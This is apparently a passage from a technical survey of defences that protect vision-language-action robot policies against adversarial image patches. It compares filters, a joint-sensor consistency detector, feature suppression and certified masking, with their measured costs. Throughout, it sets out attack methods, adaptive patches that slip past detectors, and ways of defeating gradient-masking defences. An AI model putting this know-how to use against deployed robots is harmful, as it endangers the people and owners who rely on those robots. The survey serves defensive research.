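Encoder fine-tuning, SARF and the broader training methods all change the policy's weights. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and work on the camera images or the model's internal vectors while the robot runs. These defences suit owners who cannot retrain a large policy, but they can still lower success on clean inputs by discarding detail the policy needs or by slowing the robot down.

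### Simple filters

The cheapest option is to degrade every image slightly before the policy processes it, in the hope of damaging the attacker's pattern more than the scene. Wang, Han and colleagues tried four such filters against their patches:

- JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. The quality settings ranged from 50 down to 10.
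- Bit-depth reduction cuts the number of shades in each colour channel from 256 to between 64 and 8.
- Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of a square around it, 3 to 9 pixels wide.
- Added noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.1.

They plotted failure rates on clean and attacked images for each filter, and concluded that their attack "bypasses most defense strategies".

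In most later tests, filtering images also gave little protection. Han and colleagues applied JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and noise to images containing their natural-looking patches. At the strongest compression, OpenVLA failed in 90% of runs, and pi-0-FAST, a version of pi-0 that outputs action tokens, failed in all of them. With the other two filters, both policies failed in 98% to 100% of runs. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed in 23% of runs and pi-0-FAST in 14%. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) also reports that JPEG compression and blurring gave little protection.

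Filters work better against pixel perturbations than against patches. If a filter reduces each colour channel to 8 shades, neighbouring shades are about 36 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so rounding to the nearest shade removes most changes of 8 steps or less. A patch can use the full range of colours in shapes many pixels wide, and a filter strong enough to erase those shapes would probably erase small objects too.

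JPEG compression did much better against the DRIFT patch. Tae and Lee measured the share of otherwise successful runs that the patch made fail. At quality 75 and above, that share was still 75% to 100% on Spatial and Object, but at quality 50 it was only about 2%. DRIFT's pattern may depend on fine detail that compression removes, while a natural-looking patch has more smooth shapes that survive it. When the attacker included compression in the optimisation, the share at quality 50 rose to 28.7%. Clean success ranged from 71% to 100% across all suites and settings, which is too wide a range to show how much compression reduced it.

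### Comparing the image with the joint sensors

A more selective defence checks each image for an attack and repairs it only if it detects one. The check in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) relies on sensors in the robot's joints. These measure the arm's position without using the camera, so a patch cannot falsify their readings.

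They first examined how several patches affect the encoder's vectors. With a UADA patch, the vectors at the patch's location became typical of a robot arm, as if a second arm had entered the scene. VLA-Hijack mainly weakened the vectors of the real arm. In both cases, the arm position implied by the vectors no longer matched the joint readings.

The defence has four steps:

1. Calculate where the arm should appear. The joint angles and the manufacturer's 3D model give the positions of points on the wrist, palm and gripper. The camera's known position and lens settings then place these points in the image. Every image square that contains at least one point belongs to the expected robot region.
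2. Estimate where the encoder's vectors place the arm. Each square receives a weight according to how closely its vector resembles those of a robot, and the weights sum to one.
3. Compare the two positions, and raise an alarm if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.
4. After an alarm, find the squares that contribute most to the mismatch and block them.

For the second step, Wang, Li and Xu took 1,000 clean training images per suite. From these they calculated the average vector μ of the robot squares and the covariance Σ, which describes how the entries of those vectors vary together. The distance of a new vector z from the robot squares is then

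distance to robot = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is small if z differs from the average only in ways that robot squares normally differ from one another. They calculate the distance to the background squares in the same way, and define

robot-likeness = distance to background − distance to robot

A softmax, the exponential formula also used in attention, turns these scores into the weights. The mismatch is

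mismatch = √(sum over squares of weight × (distance in the image to the expected robot region)²)

If 80% of the weight lies in the expected region and 20% lies on a patch six squares away, the mismatch is √(0.2 × 36), or about 2.7 squares. Without the patch, it would be close to zero.

To locate the patch, the defence calculates how strongly each pixel affects the mismatch, averaging over 16 noisy copies of the image. It ignores the expected robot region because the real arm also affects the mismatch. It then sets the encoder's attention to zero for the highest-ranked square and recalculates the mismatch. It repeats this with the next square until the mismatch falls below the threshold or it reaches the limit on blocked squares.

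The defence requires no retraining and no examples of attacks. Wang, Li and Xu set the threshold using clean images with patches of random noise, so that fewer than 5% of these images would raise an alarm.

### Detection rates and task success

On single images, the average detection rate was 97.8% for OpenVLA and 93.8% for pi-0. False alarms occurred on 1.7% of clean images for OpenVLA and 0.9% for pi-0, and on no more than 3.0% in any suite.

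Wang, Li and Xu also compared the consistency check with five detectors that use only the image. They scored each method by the probability that it rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the five on optimised patches measures how far an image's features are from those of known images. On these patches, it scored 0.94 to 0.99 on OpenVLA, compared with at least 0.99 for the consistency check. It scored slightly higher than the check on pi-0, perhaps because patches optimised for pi-0 look more irregular.

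The joint sensors mattered most when the attacker inserted a picture of a second robot arm. The consistency check scored 0.97 on OpenVLA and 0.95 on pi-0, while the best competing method scored 0.78 and 0.71. A natural picture of an arm has no strange texture to detect, but the joint readings show that the real arm is elsewhere.

Wang, Li and Xu then ran the policies on whole tasks, with 100 runs per suite. They optimised the patches only on Spatial and reused them on the other suites.

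| Policy and attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 0 → 64 | 0 → 73 | 1 → 70 | 7 → 42 | 91% |
| OpenVLA, UADA | 0 → 69 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 68 | 0 → 45 | 94% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0 → 68 | 0 → 67 | 0 → 68 | 1 → 45 | 91% |
| OpenVLA, second arm | 6 → 67 | 7 → 64 | 2 → 70 | 1 → 40 | 88% |
| OpenVLA, clean | 78 → 79 | 73 → 73 | 68 → 65 | 53 → 55 | – |
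| pi-0, VLA-Hijack | 12 → 84 | 25 → 97 | 40 → 94 | 8 → 82 | 96% |
| pi-0, second arm | 59 → 83 | 61 → 95 | 36 → 81 | 25 → 73 | 81% |
| pi-0, clean | 95 → 94 | 95 → 94 | 93 → 94 | 85 → 85 | – |

*Success rates in percent without and with the consistency defence, from Wang, Li and Xu. The recovered shares follow from the averages over the four suites.*

Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA's success rate on clean inputs was 68% both with and without the defence, and pi-0's fell by a quarter of a percentage point with it. With 400 runs in each condition, chance typically shifts the difference by about three points for OpenVLA and two for pi-0, so these tests could have missed a small loss.

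On a physical WidowX arm, OpenVLA was given the task of putting a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials and 5 of 20 trials with a UPA patch. With the defence, the check detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the robot completed the task in 16. None of these trials ran the defended policy on clean inputs.

### How an attacker might avoid detection

In the task runs above, the attacker made the patches without accounting for the defence. Wang, Li and Xu also tried two adaptive versions of UADA on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. One penalises changes to the real arm's vectors, and the other penalises the mismatch itself. Both attacks stayed strong when the penalty was small. As the penalty grew, the patches became better at preserving the arm's vectors or avoiding detection, but did little more damage than random noise.

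This is good evidence that UADA works largely by disturbing how the encoder represents the arm, but we can infer less from it about attacks that work differently. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that a patch designed for one task could change how an object appears to the policy without changing how the arm appears. Such a patch would be less useful to an attacker who doesn't know the task, but ruling it out would take a proof, like those some defences obtain by masking parts of the image in turn.

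Another possible weakness is a patch on the robot itself, such as the gripper sticker that DRIFT simulates. It might escape both the mismatch, which counts squares in the expected robot region as being at distance zero, and the repair, which never blocks those squares. Wang, Li and Xu moved patches to 50 positions and found that detection remained good near the arm, with scores of at least 0.90, but all the distances they report are at least one square outside the robot region.

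### What false alarms cost

A defence that repairs only suspicious images changes the policy's behaviour on clean inputs only when it raises a false alarm. Let f be the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm, and L the number of percentage points by which needless repair lowers success in those runs. All other runs proceed as before, so

clean cost = f × L

The false-alarm rates above are for single images, and f can be much higher. If each image has a false-alarm rate of p, a run has n images, and the alarms are independent, then

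f = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms were independent, OpenVLA's false-alarm rate of 1.7% per image would give a run of 200 images a 97% chance of at least one. A policy that carries out eight actions per image would need only 25 images for the same run, which lowers the chance to 35%. Successive images are similar, so real false alarms probably cluster in fewer runs. But if most clean runs did contain a false alarm, the consistency defence's occasional needless repairs would have to be doing little harm, because the defence barely reduces performance on clean inputs.

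Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, measured how harmful needless repair can be. Their defence works on vectors inside the language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few learned features, to find a feature whose strength rises and falls with the presence of a UADA patch. A simple classifier detects the patch, and the defence then subtracts part of the feature:

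new vector = vector − λ × feature strength × feature direction

The setting λ controls how much the defence removes. On clean Long tasks, pi-0.5 with only the outside camera succeeded in 54.4% of runs without the defence, 54.6% with repair after an alarm, and 35.2% with constant repair. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, succeeded in 41.4%, 36.6% and 19.0% of runs, respectively. Each figure is based on 500 runs.

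The classifier for pi-0.5 raised false alarms on up to 0.71% of images without a patch. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 images is f = 76% if the alarms are independent. If a single needless repair did as much harm as constant repair, L would be 54.4 − 35.2 = 19.2 points, and performance on clean inputs would fall by 0.76 × 19.2, or about 15 points. If the harm were proportional to the number of images repaired, performance would fall by 0.0071 × 19.2, or 0.14 points. The measured result for pi-0.5 fits the second estimate.

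SmolVLA's loss of 4.8 points is harder to explain. Horiba and colleagues set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, which would lower the score by less than half a point if the harm were proportional to that rate. Chance might account for the rest, since it typically shifts a comparison of this size by three points. Needless repairs may also do more harm at delicate moments, such as when the gripper closes on an object.

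False-alarm rates can also rise after installation. Wang, Li and Xu found that turning the camera by 5 degrees raised the mismatch enough for the check to tell shifted images from normal ones with a score of 0.95. They present this as a way to detect a bumped camera. But unless the owner recalibrates the defence, it may treat every image as attacked and block harmless squares.

Detecting an attack is of little use if the defence can't repair the image well. Horiba and colleagues' method raised pi-0.5's success from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared in ten short intervals per run, but lowered it from 12.4% to 9.0% when the patch stayed in view throughout. Perfect detection would not have helped in the second case, because repairing every image lowered success further, to 7.4%. The method did much better against an ordinary picture of a gripper, raising success from 4.4% to 33.6% when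 the picture appeared in ten intervals. That picture did more damage than the optimised UADA patch, which supports Wang, Li and Xu's view that policies are especially vulnerable to false evidence about the robot.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row before repairing anything. If alarms were independent, this would cut the 76% in the example to about 1%. However, it also delays the response to a real attack, and the robot continues to act on attacked images in the meantime.

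### Harm that remains after the patch is gone

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a late response matters in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They ran OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in both camera views and saved the complete state of the simulation at several points. From each point, they removed the patches and let the same policy continue with the remaining steps. They measured time in chunks of eight actions, each lasting 0.4 seconds, starting when the patches began to change the actions more than random noise normally does.

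A robot might fail to recover simply because it has made large errors, so the experiment included three comparisons. One used patches of random noise. The other two used clean images but added errors to the actions that were as large as those EDPA caused. One of these chose a new random direction for the error each time, and the other kept the direction fixed throughout the run.

| Chunks since the attack took effect | Long: EDPA | Long: fixed-direction errors | Long: random noise | Goal: EDPA | Goal: fixed-direction errors | Goal: random noise |
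|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 |

*Percentage of runs that OpenVLA-OFT still completed after the disturbance ended, from Wu and colleagues. Each figure comes from 69 to 93 runs.*

After two seconds of attack, the policy recovered in fewer than 40% of runs, even with perfect removal of the patch. It completed all of the same runs when undisturbed. The original OpenVLA did worse, recovering in 3.0% of runs after an EDPA attack of the same length and 42.4% after random noise.

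The patch pushed the arm in similar directions from one chunk to the next, but this cannot fully explain the lasting harm, because errors in one fixed direction did far less of it. Wu and colleagues do not identify the remaining cause. No object left the workspace and every failed run ended by running out of steps, so the damage was not strictly irreversible, and a robot with more time might have recovered more often.

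They also trained the policy to act correctly from states that the attack had caused. They switched to this version one or five chunks after the attack took effect, with the patch still in view. On Long, the success rate was 7.7% without the switch, 47.4% with a switch after one chunk and 20.5% with a switch after five. On Goal, the rates were 21.4%, 88.1% and 39.3%. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning performed about as well at both times, so the timing of the switch mattered more than the training method.

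### Editing out distractions, and the cost of delay

Another defence, BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), shows how filtering images takes extra time. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced it to remove distracting objects and backgrounds from the image. At the start of a task, the vision-language model GPT-4o lists what is irrelevant to the instruction, and a second model outlines those regions. BYOVLA then blurs each irrelevant object, or adds noise to each background region, and runs the policy again. If the predicted movement changes by more than 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background, BYOVLA paints out the object or recolours the background.

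Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a physical arm in a toy kitchen. Distracting kitchen objects lowered the success rate of Octo, a small robot policy, by 40 points from 67%, and BYOVLA restored it fully. Removing every irrelevant object did not fully restore it, probably because the training images had contained such objects and an emptied scene looked unfamiliar. Editing an image can therefore do harm even if it removes only things the task doesn't require. For OpenVLA, distractions lowered the success rate from 100% to about 60%, and BYOVLA and removing every irrelevant object each recovered 20 to 25 points.

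None of these distractions was adversarial. An adversarial patch is irrelevant to the task and strongly affects the action, so BYOVLA might remove it. But GPT-4o would first have to list the patch, and in the OpenVLA trials it often missed pot lids on the stove. In most trials, BYOVLA also chose the regions to edit only once per run, so it could miss a patch that appeared later.

Guo and colleagues later ran BYOVLA with pi-0 on LIBERO. Clean success fell from 96.0% to 95.2%, while average success under six image disturbances rose by 4.0 points. Success rose by 22.3 points with dead pixels but fell by 7.5 points under colour changes. BYOVLA was about 50 times slower than RobustVLA, which needed roughly 11 seconds of computation per run, suggesting that BYOVLA needed about nine minutes.

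On the physical robot, outlining, testing and editing the regions took about two seconds. Without this step, Octo can choose actions 13 times a second. A robot with such a defence must either stop while it waits or keep acting on old images.

Nothing in a LIBERO scene moves while the policy computes, so the benchmark does not show the effect of delay. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) modified four LIBERO tasks so that the target moves. With the target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered pi-0.5's success at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, and at grasping a moving bowl from 86.5% to 74.0%. With nearly stationary targets, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points. At 10 centimetres a second, the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the policy has to place the bowl within a zone of about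 3 centimetres around the plate's centre.

Computing the next actions while the arm is still moving can recover some of the success lost to delay. With a 200-millisecond delay, this raised pi-0.5's success at dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. The method removes the pauses, but the robot still acts on old images, and Wen and colleagues found no consistent recovery at that delay in setting-down or grasping tasks.

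A detector has to check every image, which adds a delay on clean inputs that the false-alarm formula leaves out. Wang, Li and Xu describe their consistency defence as lightweight but give no running times. Checking a clean image should add little work, since the policy calculates the encoder's vectors anyway. After an alarm, the defence needs 16 gradient calculations through the encoder and another pass for each blocked square. If a patch stays in view, the defence may have to repeat this for every image, so the robot would respond most slowly while under attack.

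## Certified defence by masking

A detector such as the joint-sensor check can miss a patch that disturbs something it does not measure. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents one for VLAs that covers any patch that fits inside a square of a chosen size, whatever the patch's pattern or position in the image.

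Certified masking comes from image classification. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of each picture with two rounds of masks, and provably labels 62.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly under any square patch covering 2% of the picture. A robot policy is harder to certify because its output is a list of numbers, so two predictions almost never agree exactly, and because each action changes what the camera shows next.

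### Why the defence uses two masks

A mask overwrites a fixed square of the image with a neutral value. With enough overlapping masks, one will hide the patch completely, but which one is unknown. Lu and colleagues use the term "anchor" for an action predicted with a single mask in place. An anchor may therefore come from an image that still shows the patch.

To test an anchor, the defence adds every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time, and predicts the action again. One of these second masks must hide the patch, and with it in place the attacked image is identical to the clean one:

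second mask(first mask(attacked image)) = second mask(first mask(clean image))

The attacker cannot influence the action predicted from the image in which a second mask covers the whole patch. If the anchor's action matches the actions predicted under all the second masks, it also matches this one, so the robot can carry out the anchor's action without knowing where the patch is.

### Laying out the masks

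Let P be the side of the largest patch to cover, M the side of a mask, and s the step from one mask to the next, all in pixels. The masks can hide every such patch if

P ≤ M − s + 1

With 75-pixel masks and 38-pixel patches, the step can be at most 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels. At that step, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 74 along one side of the image, and the next covers pixels 38 to 112. A patch that starts at pixel 37 ends at pixel 74, inside the first mask, and a patch that starts at pixel 38 lies inside the second.

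The main text of the CertVLA paper gives no image size. On the 224-pixel images that OpenVLA takes, a 75-pixel mask moving 38 pixels at a time needs (224 − 75) ÷ 38 ≈ 3.9 steps along each side, rounded up to 4. That makes five positions per side and 25 masks in total.

A 38-pixel patch covers 2.9% of such an image, and in earlier experiments patches covering about 2% were enough to make both OpenVLA and pi-0 fail most of their tasks. But many attack studies use larger patches. Xu and colleagues used patches 50 pixels wide, and Wang and colleagues tested sizes from 3% to 10% of the image. To cover 50-pixel patches with masks of the same size, the step has to shrink to 26 pixels, which takes 49 masks. A patch covering 10% of the image is about 71 pixels wide and would take 961 masks. The original 25 masks would hide a 50-pixel patch in about 55% of its possible positions, but an attacker could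 choose one of the other positions.

### Measuring agreement between actions

CertVLA compares the two predictions number by number:

distance = average of |a − b| ÷ (largest possible deviation from b)

Here b is a number in the anchor's action, and a is the same number predicted with the second mask added. The average covers all the actions the robot will carry out before it processes another image. If a number can range from −1 to 1 and the anchor's value is 0.2, the largest possible deviation is 1.2. A value of 0.5 under the second mask then contributes 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25. Wang and colleagues scaled deviations the same way to measure the effect of their attacks. On this scale, one of their UADA patches shifted OpenVLA's three position numbers by an average of 17.9%.

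Some masks change the action considerably even without an attack, for example by hiding the gripper, while a mask over an empty corner may change almost nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on clean episodes and recorded the distances for each ordered pair of masks. They call the value that 95% of these distances stay below Q, and use it as the unit for that pair:

score = distance ÷ Q

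A tiny constant added to Q prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.05 gives a score of 0.5 when a pair's Q is 0.10, but 5 when Q is 0.01.

### Setting the tolerance

The defence still needs a tolerance, the highest score that counts as agreement. Lu and colleagues first reduce each clean episode to one number:

episode score = max over decisions of [min over anchors of (max over second masks of score)]

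Lower scores are better. An anchor's score is the worst score among its second masks. A decision takes the score of its best anchor, because one good anchor is enough, and an episode takes the score of its worst decision, because one bad decision spoils the episode. For example, if the three anchors in a decision score 2.1, 0.9 and 1.4, the decision scores 0.9. If no other decision in the episode scores higher, the episode also scores 0.9.

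They then set the tolerance by conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns scores from past cases into a threshold with a known error rate. It uses n clean episodes that played no part in calculating Q. The tolerance is the k-th smallest of their scores, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of clean episodes that may exceed the tolerance. With 99 episodes and an α of 0.1, the tolerance is the 90th smallest score. If a new clean episode comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the tolerance is at most 10%.

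A lower α raises the tolerance, so more clean episodes pass, but actions that differ more also count as consistent. Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5 for their main results, which puts the tolerance at about the median clean score.

### Choosing an action

For each decision, CertVLA tests the anchors in a fixed order. It rejects an anchor as soon as a second mask gives a score above the tolerance, and the robot carries out the first anchor that passes every test. The second masks are used only for these tests, so the chosen action comes from an image with one masked square.

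If no anchor passes, the robot carries out the anchor with the lowest score recorded before the defence dropped it, and the decision is not certified. That score can be misleading, because a second mask the defence never tried might have given a much higher score. An episode is certified only if every decision in it is certified.

### What the certificate proves

In a certified episode, every group of actions the robot carries out is within the tolerance of what the policy would have predicted from the same image with the patch hidden. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence and moves the patch between decisions.

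Consistent actions do not guarantee that the robot completes its task. The patch can still push each action as far as the tolerance allows, perhaps in the same direction every time. The policy may also predict the same wrong action with one mask and with two if the first mask hides the object it needs. Lu and colleagues therefore add a condition, "dual-mask rollout correctness", which requires the task to succeed in every run whose actions all stay within the tolerance of a prediction made with the patch hidden. If the condition holds, a certificate also guarantees success.

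Nobody can check this condition for every possible run. Lu and colleagues support it by testing the policies under random masks. Counting the certified runs that failed anyway would test it more directly, but in their main results they count only runs that were both certified and successful.

The "certified success" that Lu and colleagues report also differs from PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Xiang and colleagues obtained that bound by checking clean, labelled photographs. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly under every pair of masks, no patch within the limit can change the final answer. Lu and colleagues instead measured how often the robot succeeded with a certificate under particular attacks. A different patch could not push a certified action beyond the tolerance, but it could leave more decisions uncertified. An attacked image is sure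 to get a certificate if the anchor that hides the patch passes its tests. Calibration only makes it likely that some anchor passes on a clean image, and the attacker can place the patch where that anchor does not hide it.

CertVLA can certify a decision even when the image already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that earlier masking defences cannot do this if the patch changes the classifier's answer. A running system has no correct label to compare with, so those defences would have to check that every masked prediction matches the unmasked one. The check fails because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the unmasked prediction. CertVLA avoids this by comparing anchors only with predictions that use a second mask.

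The certificate still depends on the patch staying within the size limit, which the defence cannot check. A sticker 20 pixels wide in the wrist camera's image becomes about 40 pixels wide when the camera is half as far away, and that is too large for masks designed for 38-pixel patches.

A second camera also complicates the covering condition, because the same patch appears at a different position in each view. A defence with 25 masks per view needs all 625 pairs of masks to be sure of hiding the patch in both. Lu and colleagues require the patch to stay within the size limit in every defended view, but they do not explain in the main text how they combine the masks.

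### Results in simulation and on a robot

Lu and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO, using printable patches and adversarial textures that cover the surface of an object.

| Policy | Patches: defended | Patches: certified | Textures: defended | Textures: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.75 |
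| pi-0 | 83.5 | 61.75 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| pi-0.5 | 90.75 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

*Success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, from Lu and colleagues. "Defended" counts all successful runs, and "certified" counts those in which every decision also had a certificate.*

Under patch attacks, every successful OpenVLA-OFT run had a certificate. Pi-0 often succeeded without one, especially on Spatial, where it completed 82% of runs but only 36% with a certificate. A single uncertified decision leaves the whole run without a certificate. Texture attacks were most harmful on Long, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 40% of runs.

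The simulation results include neither clean success nor undefended success under attack, so we cannot calculate how much masking lowers clean success or what share of the success lost to attacks it recovers. We can estimate a rough upper limit on the drop in clean success for OpenVLA-OFT, because *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), an attack paper with the same first author, reports that the undefended policy succeeds in 97% of clean runs. If the defended policy does no better with a patch than without one, masking lowers its clean success by at most about 3 points on average and 8 on Long. This limit is uncertain because it compares success rates from different papers.

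It is impossible to set even a rough limit on how much the defence lowers OpenVLA's success rate on clean inputs, because Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images with two masks. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 94% of attacked runs, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 76.5% for the standard model on clean inputs. The fine-tuning probably improved the policy considerably, and the results do not separate this improvement from the effect of the defence.

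On a physical Piper arm, pi-0.5 attempted a pick-and-place task ten times in each condition. It succeeded in 90% of clean attempts, 40% with a patch, and 60% with a patch and the defence. Only 30% of attempts were both successful and certified. The defence recovered two of the five successes lost to the patch, a gain that could easily be chance with so few attempts.

### What masking costs on clean inputs

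The main paper doesn't report a success rate on clean inputs with the defence running, either in simulation or on the robot. The method's design suggests three drawbacks.

Masks hide information that the policy may need. A 75-pixel mask covers 11% of a 224-pixel image, and CertVLA acts on a masked image even when there is no attack. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the masks while keeping their number at 64, both defended and certified success fell, more for OpenVLA-OFT than for pi-0. Every set of masks in this comparison could hide the patch, so the policies probably did worse because they saw less of the scene, and the same loss would occur on clean inputs.

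Using more masks reduces this problem because each one can be smaller. With 64 masks, each needs to be only 61 pixels wide to defend against 38-pixel patches, and hides 7% of the image. At this patch size, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose substantially as the number of masks increased.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser lowered a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to 96.1% and could certify only 4.8% of those images. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% when the mask was near the edge of the image, but between 50% and 59% when it covered the central number or symbol. A robot may have similar trouble if a mask hides the handle it is about to grasp.

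Saxena and colleagues then trained the larger classifier on images with two masks, much as Lu and colleagues did with OpenVLA. The share of certified images rose to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell to 93.7%. The total drop in clean accuracy grew from 3.1 to 5.5 points. They trained each version only once, so part of the 2.4-point difference could be due to chance.

The calibration level α also matters if the owner wants the robot to stop whenever a decision has no certificate. With an α of 0.5, the robot could abandon up to half of all clean episodes. Lowering α to 0.05 would reduce this to at most 5%, but it would also raise the tolerance, which would give an attacker more room to alter the actions.

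It is hard to tell how often a robot would stop. At this setting, only about half of clean episodes should pass, and a patch should make passing harder. Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked runs received a certificate. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The calibration episodes may have been harder than the test episodes, in which case the 50% figure is a poor guide to how often clean or attacked test runs pass.

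Computing time is the most obvious obstacle. With 64 masks, a decision needs at least 65 model calls, one for the first anchor and 64 for its second masks. If the defence has to run every test for all 64 anchors, it needs 64 × 65 = 4,160 calls. The published algorithm also makes one call on the unmasked image but never uses the result. At OpenVLA's normal speed of about six calls a second, a decision would take between 11 seconds and nearly 12 minutes.

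Running several masked images in parallel would shorten the wait but require more hardware. The defence could also store its predictions and reuse them for repeated images. If all masks write the same neutral value, applying them in a different order produces the same image, so half of the 4,160 calls are repeats. Saxena and colleagues used this shortcut for traffic signs. Even the minimum of 65 calls would take about 20 times as long as Zhu and colleagues' uncertified repair method, which averages 549 milliseconds per decision.

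The effect of this delay doesn't show up in LIBERO because its scenes are static. On a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres a second, an object would travel more than a metre during an 11-second decision.

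## How far the measured costs can be trusted

A masking certificate covers every patch up to a certain size, but the recovered shares for all the other defences apply only to the attacks researchers tried, and a better attack can only lower them. Most of the measured drops in performance on clean inputs are so small that chance, or a different run of the undefended policy, could account for them.

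### Fixed and re-optimised patches

Most defence experiments replay a fixed attack optimised against the undefended policy. This favours the defence, because a pattern tuned to the old encoder may work less well on the new one. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in their transfer study by rerunning the full 50,000-step EDPA optimisation for each defended version of OpenVLA-OFT.

| Defence | Goal: fixed | Goal: re-optimised | Long: fixed | Long: re-optimised |
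|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Encoder fine-tuning | 96.2 (99%) | 85.4 (84%) | 85.2 (90%) | 43.8 (41%) |
| SN-TRV | 95.4 (98%) | 81.2 (79%) | 79.4 (83%) | 46.6 (44%) |
| Spatial update only | 87.2 (87%) | 72.6 (67%) | 68.6 (70%) | 34.6 (30%) |
| Plain mean of two updates | 76.6 (73%) | 61.4 (52%) | 62.0 (63%) | 28.6 (22%) |

*OpenVLA-OFT's success rates in percent with both cameras patched, from Zhang and colleagues. The recovered shares in brackets follow from clean success rates of 97.2% on Goal and 93.2% on Long.*

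With fixed patches, encoder fine-tuning on Long appears to undo 90% of the damage. When the patches are re-optimised, it undoes only 41%, so at least 59% of the damage remains.

Fixed patches can also give a misleading ranking of defences. On Long, encoder fine-tuning beat SN-TRV by 5.8 points under the fixed attack but trailed it by 2.8 points under the re-optimised one. Encoder fine-tuning therefore lost its clear lead, though the 2.8-point gap is small enough to be chance.

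Even the 41% is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues kept EDPA's objective when they re-optimised the attack, and a real attacker could choose another. On the original OpenVLA, encoder fine-tuning gave almost no protection against AGSD, the attack that captures attention.

### How a weak attack can look like a strong defence

An attacker usually finds a patch by following the gradient, which measures how fast the attacker's objective would rise as each pixel changes. The search moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A defence can make this search fail even though harmful patches still exist.

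Suppose a filter rounds each colour channel to 8 shades, about 36 brightness steps apart. Changing a pixel by one step usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point. But a change of 20 steps can push the pixel into the next shade, and enough of these changes may still make the robot fail. The attacker can find these changes by calculating the gradient as if the filter were absent, or with a search that doesn't use gradients. Zhang and colleagues warn in the SARF paper that this is why defences that clean up the input need adaptive tests, and cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on the "false sense of security" that hidden gradients create.

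Gradients can also disappear by accident. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) attacked OpenVLA with pixel perturbations and found that the model's standard image processing blocks gradients from reaching the pixels. The attack worked only after Tai rebuilt that stage. An attack run through the standard code could have failed for this reason alone, making the model look robust when it wasn't.

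An attack that needs no gradients can help detect gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are too uninformative to guide an attack. Tai ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, on the undefended OpenVLA. With 200 tries at a bound of 8/255, it shifted the predicted actions by an average of 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the suite. The gradient-based attack shifted them by 0.72 to 0.92 across the bounds tested, so the gradients were clearly useful. If random search did better than the gradient-based attack on a fine-tuned encoder, the encoder's gradients would probably be masked.

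Tests of flow-matching policies can be badly misleading even without an added defence. Tae and Lee compared their DRIFT patch with patches of random noise and with their own versions of UADA and EDPA, giving each optimised attack the same number of steps.

| Policy | Random noise | UADA | EDPA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 25.3 | 99.8 |
| pi-0.5 | 6.5 | 30.5 | 1.5 | 99.3 |

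*Percentage of otherwise solvable LIBERO tasks that each patch made the policy fail, from Tae and Lee. Patches were 32 pixels wide for pi-0, except for EDPA's, and 64 pixels wide in all other cases.*

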